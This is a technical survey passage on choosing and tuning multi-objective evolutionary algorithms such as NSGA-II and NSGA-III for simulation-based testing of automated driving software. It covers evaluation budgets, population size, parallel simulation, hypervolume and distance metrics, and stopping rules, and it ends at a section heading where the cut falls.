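Deb and Jain published NSGA-III in 2014 for problems with many objectives. It keeps non-dominated sorting but replaces crowding distance with a fixed set of directions in objective space. The algorithm rescales every objective to run from about 0 to 1, places reference points evenly on the surface where the coordinates add up to 1, and draws a line from the origin through each point. With three objectives and steps of one third, there are ten points, including (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The algorithm assigns each scenario to the nearest line. To fill the remaining places from the last front, it repeatedly finds the line with the fewest scenarios already selected and adds the closest available scenario from that line. A scenario that is fairly bad on every objective can therefore survive because it is the only one near the central line, regardless of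 how its neighbours rank on single objectives. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (Opris, 2026) describes these steps in detail.

The tester has to choose how many reference directions NSGA-III uses, and the number grows fast as the steps between them get smaller. With seven objectives, steps of one half give 28 directions and steps of one third give 84. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025) examines the OneMinMax benchmark with a population smaller than the Pareto front. Driving tests are in the same situation because continuous measurements allow infinitely many trade-offs. On OneMinMax, NSGA-III spread its solutions well when there were no more directions than solutions, but could do badly when there were more. By that standard, a population of 50 should have 28 directions rather than 84.

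By contrast, a lemma in Opris's 2026 paper guarantees that NSGA-III never loses a point on the front, but only with an extremely fine set of directions. For the 40-digit problem with four objectives, that means about 5.6 million directions for 441 points. The lemma doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it assumes a population large enough to hold the entire front. The strongest guarantees for NSGA-III therefore apply to settings that no driving test would use.

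Recent work has mostly strengthened the case for NSGA-III on artificial problems. Opris (2025) proved in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* that, for certain population sizes, NSGA-III beats NSGA-II even on the two-objective problem OneMinMax. The 2026 paper shows that crossover can greatly speed up NSGA-III on a problem where the search must change several digits at once to make progress.

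### FITEST: one best test for each failure

Researchers testing driving software encountered this problem before most of this theory existed. FITEST, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues published in 2018, looks for failures that arise when several driving functions control the same car. *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, 2019) describes its tests on SafeDrive, a system from the supplier IEE with four functions: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. If cruise control signals the car to accelerate while pedestrian protection signals it to brake, an integration component selects which command to pass on, and its rules may cause it to pass on the wrong one.

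The search has nine variables, including the speeds of two cars and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign and the density of fog. There are five requirements, such as hitting no pedestrian and stopping at a stop sign. FITEST creates an objective for every pairing of a requirement with a branch of the integration component's code, so ten branches would mean 50 objectives. Each objective runs from 3 down to 0 in stages:

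- above 2, the simulation has not yet executed the branch
- between 1 and 2, it has, but the component has not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one
- between 0 and 1, the component has done so, but the car has not broken the requirement
- at 0, all three have happened at the same moment

For each objective still above 0, FITEST keeps the one test that comes closest to 0, instead of using dominance to select survivors. When a test reaches 0 on an objective, the program stores the test in an archive and removes that objective from the search. The population therefore tends to shrink, which saves simulations. The reasoning, taken from an earlier algorithm for testing ordinary software called MOSA, is that a tester wants a test that triggers each failure and has no use for a compromise that nearly triggers several.

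Ben Abdessalem ran FITEST with three sets of objectives on two versions of SafeDrive, repeating each combination 20 times for 12 hours per run. A result counted as an interaction failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four functions running but met it when the function responsible for that requirement ran alone.

| Average number of interaction failures | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
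| Full objectives | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Without the "less safe command" stage | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Code branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three versions executed every branch, so covering the code was not enough to expose the failures. IEE's engineers looked at four randomly chosen failures, agreed that interactions had caused them, and said they had not known about any of them. But all three versions used the same selection method, so the experiment compares only their objectives. Ben Abdessalem did not run NSGA-II or NSGA-III on SafeDrive. The argument for keeping one best test per objective is based on MOSA's record with ordinary software and on running time. In a preliminary run, MOSA with a population of 50 took more than 24 hours to complete ten generations.

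In the same dissertation, a second search called RUFI repairs the faults. It changes the conditions and order of the integration component's rules until the car meets the requirements in the tests.

### EMOOD: combinations of broken requirements

A car that collides while speeding may have a different fault from one that collides within the limit. EMOOD, from 2021, therefore searches for combinations of broken requirements. In *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a prototype path planner from Mazda, built for trying out testing methods. They set seven requirements, covering steering angle, distance from other objects, the speed limit, red lights, lane keeping, and changes in speed and in acceleration. Each can be broken or met, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

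EMOOD picks one combination of requirement violations as its target and runs NSGA-III with seven objectives. The search favours scenarios in which the car does worse on the requirements that the target lists as broken and better on the others. EMOOD then picks a new target by adding together two rankings, criticality and likelihood. Criticality puts unstable steering above collisions, collisions above traffic offences, and traffic offences above discomfort. Likelihood depends on earlier searches. If a search finds its target combination, EMOOD treats the smaller combinations within it as more likely to be possible, and if the search fails, it treats them as less likely.

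Luo and colleagues used two traffic situations, an overtaking manoeuvre with 15 search variables and a right turn with 12. Each method had 20,000 evaluations per run and ten runs:

| Average number of combinations found | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| NSGA-III, always aiming to break all seven | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| NSGA-III, new targets by criticality | 26.0 | 25.6 |
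| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

In the right-turn case, NSGA-III with a fixed target found hardly more than random search. Most of the improvement there came from changing the target, so the results are stronger evidence for EMOOD's way of setting goals than for reference directions. Luo and colleagues did not test NSGA-II with the same targets.

Counting combinations also treats slight and serious violations alike. In the most critical right-turn scenario that only EMOOD found, the car broke four requirements and hit another vehicle, but it exceeded the speed limit by just 0.15 m/s. This slight violation still led Luo and colleagues to suspect that the planner gave too little weight to the limit. They increased the penalty for breaking it and ran the scenario again, and the car broke no requirement.

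### Merging, dropping or changing the algorithm

A tester with seven or eight measurements has to decide whether to make all of them objectives. The simplest option is to merge some, but a weighted sum requires the tester to decide how many metres count as much as one second, and it can miss failures in the middle of the front. FITEST's stages avoid that decision because progress on a later stage counts only after the earlier one is complete. This works when events have a natural order, such as a wrong command before a crash, but not for two dangers that can occur separately.

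Dropping an objective does less harm than one might expect. If two measures agree among the dangerous scenarios, the search can use just one as an objective, and the oracle can still check both in every simulation. Random search in the EMOOD study used no objectives and still found between 12 and 21 combinations on average.

If more than three objectives still remain and they really do conflict, the choice of algorithm depends on what the tester wants. FITEST's selection suits a tester who wants one failing test per requirement. NSGA-III or the truthful crowding distance makes more sense for a tester who wants to see the trade-offs, and the truthful crowding distance is the smaller change to an existing NSGA-II program. A quick check is to count the scenarios in the first front in the first generation or two. If they already outnumber the places in the population, dominance no longer determines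 which scenarios survive.

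## Choosing the population size and the number of generations

The number of evaluations in an NSGA-II run is the population size times the number of generations. Simulation takes nearly all the run's time, so a tester with a fixed number of hours can run more scenarios in each generation or more generations, but not both.

### What a given time buys

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues found that each simulation of the pedestrian-warning system took two minutes on average, ranging from 1.2 to 3.4 minutes. They gave each run 150 minutes, which they considered a practical limit. That is enough time for about 75 evaluations, or seven full generations with a population of ten. The first generation is random, so the algorithm selects and breeds only six times.

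The valet parking study by Sorokin and colleagues had a much faster simulation. Simulating its grid of 15,625 scenarios took about 43 hours, or roughly 10 seconds each. A search with a population of 40 scenarios and 50 generations requires 2,000 evaluations, so one run takes about five and a half hours. At two minutes per simulation, the same run would take almost three days, and the ten repeats would take about four weeks.

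Other simulators run at speeds between these or well outside them. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that CARLA runs a 30-second scenario in about 20 to 25 seconds with the graphics switched off. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured about 30 seconds per test in CARLA, including the search program's own overhead, and 320 seconds in BeamNG.tech, which also models how car bodies deform. At the *SimFusion* speeds, one machine can run 1,440 evaluations in 12 hours with CARLA and 135 with BeamNG.tech.

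Testers can sometimes shorten the simulations themselves. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues stopped a run early if the remaining seconds could no longer change the objective values, for example because the car had already passed the pedestrian. A simpler simulator also saves time, but its results may be wrong. In one SimFusion scenario, a simple simulator ran 663 tests in three hours and CARLA ran 360. Only 17 failures from the simple simulator also occurred in CARLA, while the search that used CARLA throughout found 76. (A learned predictor can replace some simulations too, with similar risks.)

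### More scenarios or more generations

Suppose a tester has 75 evaluations, and failures fill 5 per cent of the search space. The table shows some ways to divide the evaluations into generations, along with the chance that the first, random population contains a failure.

| Population | Generations | Rounds of breeding | Chance of a failure in the first population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
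| 25 | 3 | 2 | 72% |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 54% |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | 23% |

With a budget of 75 simulations, a population of 75 is random search. It almost certainly contains a failure, but the budget runs out before the algorithm can use the results to breed new scenarios. A population of five allows 14 rounds of breeding, but each round has only five scenarios to draw on.

Small populations also lose their variety sooner. Suppose one scenario dominates all the others, so it wins every tournament it enters. Without crossover and mutation, if its copies make up a share p of one generation, they make up 1 − (1 − p)² of the next on average. Starting from a single scenario, the copies pass half of a population of 10 after three generations and half of a population of 40 after five.

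Crowding distance also works badly in a very small population. With the three objectives of the pedestrian-warning study, infinite crowding distances can protect up to six scenarios at the extremes of the front. That could leave only four places for the scenarios in between in a population of ten, and none in a population of five. A larger population can hold more of the front, including the middle.

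Having few generations also limits how far mutation can move a scenario. With the usual mutation index of 20, the average step is about 4.5 per cent of a variable's range, so six such steps in the same direction cover only 27 per cent. If the first population has no scenario near a dangerous start time, six rounds of small steps may not reach that time. Lowering the index to 5 helps by raising the average step to 14 per cent. Changing more variables at a time also helps. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues raised their mutation rate because small trials suggested that more exploration gave better results.

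Their experiment also gives a rough lower limit on the number of generations. The quality of the results varied greatly from run to run during the first 50 minutes (about 25 evaluations, or two and a half generations), so two or three generations are probably too few for selection to have a reliable effect. The best balance between population size and number of generations is harder to determine, because the driving studies generally report results for only one population size per scenario.

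### Settings in published studies

The largest population in the table below comes from *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026). The tool of the same name distorts the camera images driving software receives, for example with blur, noise or rain, and searches for combinations of distortion and road that make the software fail. The three SimFusion rows are for the searches that used only the detailed simulator, and their generation counts are averages over six runs.

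| Study | Population | Generations | Crossover rate | Mutation rate | Simulator | Time per run | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, pedestrian warning | 10 | about 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Prescan | 2.5 h | a small population leaves time for more generations |
| Sorokin and colleagues, valet parking | 40 | 50 | 0.6 | 1/3 | Prescan | about 5.5 h | more generations brought little in preliminary runs |
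| Cavaleri and colleagues, EVITA on FrenetiX | 10 at the start | set by time | – | 1/number of cars, then 1/3 per attribute | CommonRoad | 3 h | same settings as the rival method where possible |
| Leonhard and colleagues, PerturbationDrive | 75 | 50 | – | – | Udacity, DonkeyCar or CARLA | about 31 h | none |
| Sorokin and colleagues, SimFusion, crossing pedestrian | 20 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.33 | CARLA | 3 h | preliminary runs and best practice |
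| Sorokin and colleagues, SimFusion, car cutting in | 15 | about 21 | 0.6 | 0.25 | CARLA | 2.5 h | preliminary runs and best practice |
| Sorokin and colleagues, SimFusion, lane change | 10 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | BeamNG.tech | 6 h | simulations take longer |

The budgets range from 70 to 3,750 evaluations. Testers with slow simulators mostly chose small populations, which kept the number of generations from falling even further. In the lane-change scenario, a generation of ten individuals took between 40 and 60 minutes, and four of the six runs completed only six generations, at which point NSGA-II is still close to random search.

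Related methods have used more extreme settings. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses a population of only five because each test takes about two minutes. It allows 500 simulations per run, which would take nearly 17 hours if run one after another. CORTEX-AVD, the single-score search by Shimanuki and colleagues, uses a population of 100 scenarios and 30 generations because preliminary experiments suggested that these settings balanced performance and computation well. Its 36,000 simulations took about 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds each, so one search of 3,000 simulations takes around 11 hours.

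*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) deals with ships and underwater vehicles. It uses a population of ten and 1,000 generations, and repeats every search 30 times. If each simulation took two minutes, one search would take about two weeks, and all 30 repeats would take more than a year. It therefore makes little sense to copy a population size from another study without comparing simulation times.

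### PerturbationDrive and its 7,500 evaluations

PerturbationDrive's default settings, a population of 75 scenarios and 50 generations, should give 3,750 evaluations. Leonhard and colleagues write "up to 7,500" without explaining the figure. It is exactly twice 3,750, so they most likely count the 75 parents as well as the 75 offspring in every generation. NSGA-II doesn't simulate the parents again, so if that is right, the tool runs about 3,750 simulations.

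The choice of algorithm is another possible explanation. PerturbationDrive uses NSGAII-DT, a variant introduced by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues in 2018. It fits a decision tree to the results so far, then searches separately in the parts of the search space where failures seem common. The number of evaluations then depends on how many such parts the tree finds, which would fit the words "up to" but wouldn't produce a factor of exactly two. The difference matters for planning because each scenario lasts 30 seconds and the tool runs the simulation in real time, so 3,750 evaluations take about 31 hours and 7,500 take about 63.

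Neither figure includes the simulations run to prepare the search. The search has four variables: the number of turns in the road, its average curvature, the type of distortion and the distortion's intensity. The types have no natural order, but small mutation steps make sense only if neighbouring types have similar effects. Leonhard and colleagues therefore first ran 2,450 scenarios (49 distortions at five intensities on ten roads) and ranked the distortions by how badly they affected a lane-keeping network. This took about two thirds as many simulations as the default search. Other users can reuse the ranking, although it may not suit driving software that reacts differently to distortions such as fog and blur.

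PerturbationDrive has four objectives: the average and the largest distance from the lane centre, the time until failure, and an indicator of whether the drive failed. If they were independent, one scenario would dominate the other in only one of eight random pairs, which is an argument for a large population. But the average and the largest distance probably rank most pairs of scenarios the same way. The search also maximises the time until failure, so it ranks the later failure higher when two drives are equally bad.

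### Tuned settings and copied ones

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues say that they couldn't tune their settings systematically because the simulations took too long. They took the crossover rate from a recommended range of 0.45 to 0.95. They chose a mutation rate of 0.5 after small trials, although the usual advice is 1/n for n variables, which would have been 0.2.

Sorokin and colleagues took their valet parking rates from published guidelines, with 0.6 for crossover and 1/3 for mutation, which is again 1/n. They ran preliminary experiments, but they used the same rates in the other half of their study, which tests software that recognises handwritten digits, and one pair of values is unlikely to be the best for both. The SimFusion paper gives a crossover rate of 0.6 and mutation rates of about 1/n in its table of settings, but 0.8 and 0.2 in the text.

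Other values come directly from software libraries. The ship study uses the default settings of PlatEMO, a collection of optimisation algorithms. PerturbationDrive's mutation index of 20 matches the default that nextnano's *Evolutionary Algorithms* lists for pymoo, the Python library on which OpenSBT builds. The same list gives a default crossover probability of 0.5, whereas a software manual, *Configuring the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm (NSGA-II) Technique*, recommends 0.9 to 1.0.

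A low crossover rate can waste evaluations on duplicate scenarios. At a rate of 0.6, 40 per cent of children start as copies of a parent. If each of three variables then mutates with probability 1/3, none of them changes in (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of cases. About 12 per cent of all children would then be duplicates, or some 240 simulations in a run of 2,000. With the pedestrian-warning settings, only 0.3 per cent would be duplicates. SimFusion discards any scenario that matches an earlier one and generates another, and testers using low rates should check that their program does the same.

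Proper tuning is rare because results vary so much by chance. In the crossing-pedestrian scenario, six SimFusion runs that used the same settings and only the detailed simulator each found between 32 and 150 failures, with an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 41. If another population size raised the average by a fifth, a standard formula shows that a tester would need more than 100 runs of each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At three hours per run, that is about two weeks of computing for each setting. *TESTNAV*, however, has a search space of only 1,296 points, which made 5,120 tuning runs practical. The population size chosen was 110, the largest option.

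A tester who has already run a grid of simulations could use the results to compare population sizes and numbers of generations. For valet parking, a program could look up the nearest of the 15,625 grid points instead of calling the simulator, so thousands of practice searches would take minutes. The best settings for that scenario might not suit another one, but they would at least be based on some evidence.

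### Running simulations in parallel

The scenarios in one generation are independent, so they can run in parallel on several copies of the simulator. The generations must run in sequence, because the algorithm needs all the objective values from one generation before it can select scenarios for the next. Even with unlimited machines, 50 generations at two minutes per simulation would take at least 100 minutes. Extra machines therefore allow a larger population with little increase in running time, but they can't speed up a search that already has one machine per scenario.

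In OpenSBT, the user supplies the scenario file, the search variables with their limits, the objectives, the oracle and a connection to the simulator. OpenSBT passes each whole population to this connection at once. With CARLA, the scenarios go into a queue, and each of several worker threads takes the next one when its own copy of the simulator is free. The search continues when all the simulations have finished. Sorokin and colleagues give an example command with a population of 50 and a limit of two hours. At 30 seconds per simulation, one copy of CARLA would complete just under five generations in two hours, and five copies could complete about 24.

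The example in OpenSBT's documentation uses a population of 20 and 50 generations with a simplified simulator that needs no graphics card. Running it takes little compute, so it can be used to check the set-up before a long run. OpenSBT saves each run's settings, including the population size and the number of generations, to a file. Publishing that file with a paper would help resolve contradictions like the one in SimFusion, which builds on OpenSBT.

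Drivora, by Cheng and colleagues, distributes N scenarios over K containers, each with its own copy of CARLA. Earlier CARLA test platforms ran one scenario at a time. Cheng and colleagues report that the number of scenarios per hour grows almost in proportion to K, as long as N is at least K. Drivora also connects 12 driving systems and five testing methods to the same simulator. This makes comparisons easier, because several older methods, including AV-Fuzzer, relied on LGSVL, a simulator that its developer no longer supports.

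Uneven simulation times reduce the gain from running scenarios in parallel. Suppose a tester runs ten pedestrian-warning scenarios on ten machines. The scenarios need 20 minutes of computing in total, but the generation lasts as long as its slowest scenario. If that one takes 3.4 minutes, the ten machines are only about six times as fast as one. With 40 scenarios in a queue, a machine that finishes early takes another scenario, and the generation needs between 8 and about 11 minutes instead of 80. Ideally, then, the population should be several times the number of machines. It should also be an exact multiple of that number, because 12 scenarios on ten machines take about as long as 20.

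Testers who repeat the whole search can give each run its own machine, so that no machine waits for another and the population can be as small as they like. However, the first complete result arrives much later.

### A worked budget

A team has four machines for 62 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and a simulator that takes 30 seconds per scenario. The team wants to compare NSGA-II with random search and run each method ten times, for a total of 20 runs.

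1. Keep seven hours in reserve for crashes and for repeating failures. The remaining 55 hours on four machines give 220 machine-hours.
2. Divide by 20 runs, which gives 11 hours per run.
3. Divide by 30 seconds, which gives 1,320 evaluations per run.
4. Split these into, for example, 40 scenarios and 33 generations.

Each machine does five runs, one after the other. Alternatively, the team could spread every generation over all four machines. A generation would then take five minutes and a run 2.75 hours, so a mistake in the objectives would show up on Friday night instead of Saturday morning. All 20 runs would still take 55 hours, plus any time machines spend waiting.

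The same weekend buys very different searches with other simulators:

| Time per simulation | Evaluations per run | Possible population × generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3,960 | 60 × 66 |
| 30 s | 1,320 | 40 × 33 |
| 2 min | 330 | 15 × 22 |
| 320 s | 123 | 10 × 12 |

The splits in the last column are a matter of judgement, letting the population grow with the budget but keeping at least 12 generations. With the slowest simulator, the team might prefer six repeats, as in SimFusion, which would leave about 200 evaluations per run, enough for a population of ten over 20 generations. Ten repeats are common, though, and the ship study used 30 and the pedestrian-warning study 40. In the latter, the worst NSGA-II run had a much lower hypervolume than the worst run of a variant that used learned predictors, so a single run of plain NSGA-II may give a poor result.

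Both methods should get the same number of evaluations, but a program that checks the budget only between generations can exceed it. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* reports that some of its methods slightly exceeded 500 simulations for this reason. It corrected the comparison by interpolating each method's results to the same budget. A tester can avoid the issue by choosing a budget that is a multiple of the population size, such as 1,320 evaluations for a population of 40.

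A team that only wants to find failures doesn't need the random runs for comparison. It could instead make the ten NSGA-II runs twice as long, or do 20 runs of the original length and pool their failures. Doing 20 runs is safer if earlier runs stopped improving before the end, because each new run starts from a different random population and may find failures in a part of the search space that the others missed. The seven reserved hours would leave time for up to 3,360 more simulations at 30 seconds each, enough to rerun several hundred failing scenarios a few times and see which fail again.

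## Checking whether the search has converged

A tester watching an NSGA-II run wants to know whether more generations would still improve the results. On a mathematical test problem with a known Pareto front, the tester can measure the population's distance from that front. The true front for a driving test is unknown because the objectives have no formula. The tester can only get their values by running the simulator, and cannot simulate every permitted combination of settings because there are infinitely many.

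When the search space is small and discrete, the true front can be established by testing every combination. *TESTNAV*, which tests image, text and code models, did this for all 1,296 combinations of disturbances. NSGA-II had to try between 35.8 and 89.3 per cent of them to find the whole front. On the valet parking grid of 15,625 points, the same shares would mean roughly 5,600 to 14,000 simulations, but that study's budget was 2,000. The problems are too different for a close comparison, but a tester should not expect to recover a complete front.

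Testers measure how much of the objective space their Pareto front covers, or how far it lies from the best front anyone has found so far.

### Hypervolume

The *hypervolume* of a set of scenarios is the volume of all points z for which some scenario in the set dominates z and z dominates a fixed reference point r. With two objectives, it is an area.

In the eight-scenario example, the merged first front consists of A, B, C, D and E. Let the reference point be 5 m and 0 m/s, which is less dangerous than any of them. The area then splits into vertical strips, one for each scenario:

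| Scenario | Strip (m) | Speed (m/s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| E | 1.4 to 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.26 |
| C | 2.0 to 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.60 |
| D | 3.5 to 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.20 |
| Total | | | 10.28 |

When NSGA-II drops E, B's strip extends to 2.0 m and the area loses a rectangle 0.6 m wide and 0.3 m/s high. The four survivors cover 10.10, which is less than 2 per cent below the previous area, even though E was the only failure among the eight.

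The population still improved in that generation, because the four parents had a hypervolume of only 8.46. But the hypervolume can fall from one generation to the next. Suppose the only useful child of A, B, C and D comes within 2.1 m at 2.41 m/s. It is slightly faster than C and slightly further away, so neither dominates the other. C has a smaller crowding distance than the child (0.71 against 0.72), so the algorithm drops C, and the hypervolume falls from 10.10 to 10.05.

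Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured hypervolume every ten minutes on the pedestrian-warning system and found that it sometimes fell. They attribute this to crowding distance, which favours scenarios in sparse areas even if these lie slightly further from the best known front. Kitamura and Tanabe (2026), in *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, show the same behaviour on a standard test problem. They point out that stopping a run early can therefore leave the tester with a better population than letting it continue.

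Using the archive of all evaluated scenarios avoids this. If a program computes the hypervolume from every non-dominated scenario found so far and keeps the reference point fixed, the value can never fall. In the example, it would stay at 10.28 or rise. *Biobjective Performance Assessment with the COCO Platform* (2016), which describes software for comparing optimisers, measures quality this way. It notes that this also makes algorithms with different population sizes directly comparable.

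### Distance to a reference front

The other common measures use a *reference front* R in place of the true one. Testers usually build it by merging the results from every run of every method they are comparing and keeping only the non-dominated solutions. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues merged the results of random search and two versions of NSGA-II.

*Generational distance* (GD) is the average distance from each scenario in a set S to the nearest point of R. *Inverted generational distance* (IGD) goes the other way and averages over the points of R:

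GD(S) = (1/|S|) Σ min d(s, r), summed over all s in S, with the minimum over r in R

IGD(S) = (1/|R|) Σ min d(r, s), summed over all r in R, with the minimum over s in S

Here d is the straight-line distance between objective values, and lower is better for both GD and IGD. In the example, let R be the merged front of five and S the four survivors, with each objective divided by its range on the front. All four survivors are on R, so GD is 0 even though E is missing. IGD is 0.043, because E is 0.213 from its nearest survivor, B, and the other four points of R are at distance zero. Even a set with one scenario has a GD of 0 if that scenario is on the reference front.

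GD can even score a dominated solution better than the one that dominates it. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) give an example in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* with two objectives to be minimised and a reference front of (1, 0) and (0, 10). The solution (2, 5) is better than (3, 9) on both objectives, but its GD is worse (5.1 against 3.2) because (3, 9) lies near (0, 10). A corrected version, GD⁺, counts only the objectives on which the reference point is better. GD⁺ ranks them correctly, with 2 for (2, 5) and 3 for (3, 9).

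IGD has a different weakness when the reference front comes from the competing methods. In another of their examples, one method finds three widely spread solutions and a second finds two solutions in between. The first has the better IGD, 1.41 against 2.12. Adding a third method with results similar to the second's puts more points near the second method's solutions in the merged front. The second method then has the better IGD, 1.72 against 1.82, although the results of the first two methods haven't changed.

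A merged front also contains only solutions that the runs found. If every method misses the same dangerous region of the search space, a set can have a GD and an IGD of zero and still miss that region.

### Reference points and units

Hypervolume depends on where the tester puts the reference point. Suppose one search returns A and D, the two ends of the example front, and another returns B, C and E, the points in the middle.

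| Reference point | A and D | B, C and E |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m, 1.0 m/s | 0 | 3.08 |
| 5 m, 0 m/s | 7.20 | 9.18 |
| 20 m, 0 m/s | 49.20 | 45.18 |

With the reference speed at 0 m/s, the ends score higher whenever the reference distance is more than about 10 m, because D has the highest speed and so contributes a very wide strip. A tester could easily choose 20 m by using the largest distance seen in any run, and would then prefer the search that missed the failure. The first row uses the *nadir point*, which combines the worst values on the front, and the two ends score zero with it.

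Li and colleagues surveyed 95 studies that applied multi-objective search to software engineering. They could not determine the reference point in 23 of the 48 studies that used hypervolume. Of the rest, ten used the worst values found, nine the nadir point and six the limits of the problem. A common choice is a point one tenth of the front's range beyond the nadir point, which would be 3.8 m and 0.82 m/s here. For testers who care most about extreme results, Li and colleagues suggest a point a full range beyond the nadir point. There is no agreed rule, so a paper that reports hypervolume should state its reference point.

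Changing the units multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. It can change a ranking by distance, because distance combines the objectives. For example, two scenarios near E could be at 1.7 m and 2.1 m/s and at 1.4 m and 1.9 m/s. With speeds in metres per second, their distances from the reference front are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second is closer. With speeds in kilometres per hour, the distances are 0.30 and 0.54, so the first is closer.

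Dividing each objective by its range removes the units, but it makes the result depend on the most extreme scenarios in the merged front. After rescaling, the first scenario is slightly closer, at a distance of 0.100 compared with 0.111 for the second. If one more run adds a scenario in which the car stops 10 cm from the pedestrian, the speed range grows from 1.8 to 2.8 m/s and the second scenario is closer again. A tester should therefore fix the scaling before comparing methods, for instance by using the limits in the system's specification.

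### Fixed budgets

The simplest stopping rule is to set a number of evaluations or hours in advance. Kitamura and Tanabe report that most studies of multi-objective evolutionary search still do this. The rule needs no reference point, and because it ignores the results, a plateau or an erratic simulator can't trigger it too early. However, the tester has to guess the limit, and may stop the search while it is still improving or waste simulations after it has stopped improving.

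The budget can also affect which method looks better. On the pedestrian-warning system, a version of NSGA-II with learned predictors began to outperform the plain version after about 50 minutes, but the gap in average hypervolume narrowed after 120, so a study that stopped at 100 minutes would have made the predictors look more useful than one that stopped at 150. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) list the termination condition as one of four choices that make fair comparison difficult, along with population size, indicators and test problems.

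### Stopping when nothing improves

A second rule stops the search when the best hypervolume so far has not risen for T generations. It requires a reference point, a value for T and, ideally, a minimum improvement that counts as a rise. The search must also run for T generations without improvement before it stops. With the valet parking population of 40 and ten seconds per simulation, T = 10 means 400 extra simulations, which take more than an hour.

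*Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), which applies evolutionary search to flood planning, uses a version of this rule. It stops when the hypervolume changes by less than the volume of one small box over a window of generations, and it recommends a short window if evaluations are expensive. A short window saves simulations but increases the risk of stopping on a plateau. Suppose a search has temporarily stalled and each generation has a 10 per cent chance of making progress. A rule with T = 10 would stop 35 per cent of such searches too early, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰. With T = 20, the share drops to 12 per cent.

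An erratic simulator can make a search appear to be improving after it has converged. Suppose a scenario has an average closest distance of 1 m, but repeated simulations of it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A search that tries 40 near-copies will record a minimum of about 0.78 m on average, and after 400 copies about 0.70 m. The hypervolume keeps rising even though the search has found nothing new. Noise can also stop a search too early, if one result is so extreme by chance that later scenarios cannot beat it. Rerunning the scenarios on the front a few times shows how large these effects are, and the smallest improvement that counts as progress should be larger than the noise.

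Stopping rules of this kind are very sensitive to their settings. Kitamura and Tanabe compared five on standard test problems, each with up to 100,000 evaluations. One never stopped a search at its default threshold of 0.0001, so they raised the threshold to 0.12. Another, called online convergence detection, came last on the two-objective problems when it counted every improvement in hypervolume, but first when it counted only improvements larger than 0.1. With a population of 100, those searches could run for 1,000 generations. Many searches for driving scenarios run for 50 or fewer, which leaves less data for detecting a trend.

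### The running performance metric

Julian Blank and Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a third approach in 2020 that needs neither the true front nor a hypervolume reference point. *Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization* (2020) describes it. At generation t, a program collects the non-dominated scenarios found so far and uses them as the reference front. It then computes a distance such as IGD for each generation up to t and plots the values as a curve.

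In the eight-scenario example, the first generation is A, E, F and H and the second is A, B, C and D. The IGD of the non-dominated members, measured against the merged front of five scenarios, falls from 0.255 in the first generation to 0.043 in the second, which is a large improvement. If an IGD curve is flat over its last ten generations, those generations added little.

The reference front changes during the search, so the program must recalculate the whole curve each time. This requires the objective values from every generation but no extra simulations. *Shock compression-based equation of state for perfluorohexane* (2025), a study of a liquid's physics, uses a related stopping rule. It tracks the best and worst values on the front and the IGD between successive generations, and requires the changes to stay within a tolerance of 0.001, with a window of 100 generations. According to the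 paper, rescaling the earlier results takes considerable computation, though this would be minor compared with a driving simulation. The main obstacle is the window, because a valet parking run with 50 generations would end before filling half of it.

Experimenters who can run only a few evaluations use shorter windows. *On the parametrisation of motion kinematics for experimental aerodynamic optimisation* (2021) measures the generational distance between one front and the next. It declares convergence when that distance is at most 0.005 and has changed by no more than 0.0005 per generation for two generations in a row. Two generations with so little change can easily occur by chance while the search is on a plateau.

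The running metric has the same weakness. If the search is stuck, the reference front is stuck too, and the curve flattens as it would at the true front. If an erratic simulator produces a lucky result, that result stays in the reference front and makes later generations look worse than they are.

All of these rules use objective values. *pymoo* (2020), on the Python library behind OpenSBT, also describes a rule based on the search variables. The rule tracks the largest distance from a solution to its closest neighbour in the previous generation, over the last k generations, and stops the search when this falls below a threshold. In valet parking, such a rule could detect that the search had moved from early, slow pedestrians to late, fast ones even if the distances and speeds on the front had stayed the same.

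A tester can try out stopping rules without running the simulator again. Kitamura and Tanabe point out that a rule doesn't affect a search until it ends it, so they save each generation's members and objective values in files and replay the files to see where each rule would have stopped. They compare that point with the last generation in which the best hypervolume rose. A team that tests new versions of the same software every week could use last month's runs to choose T.

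### Why one run proves little

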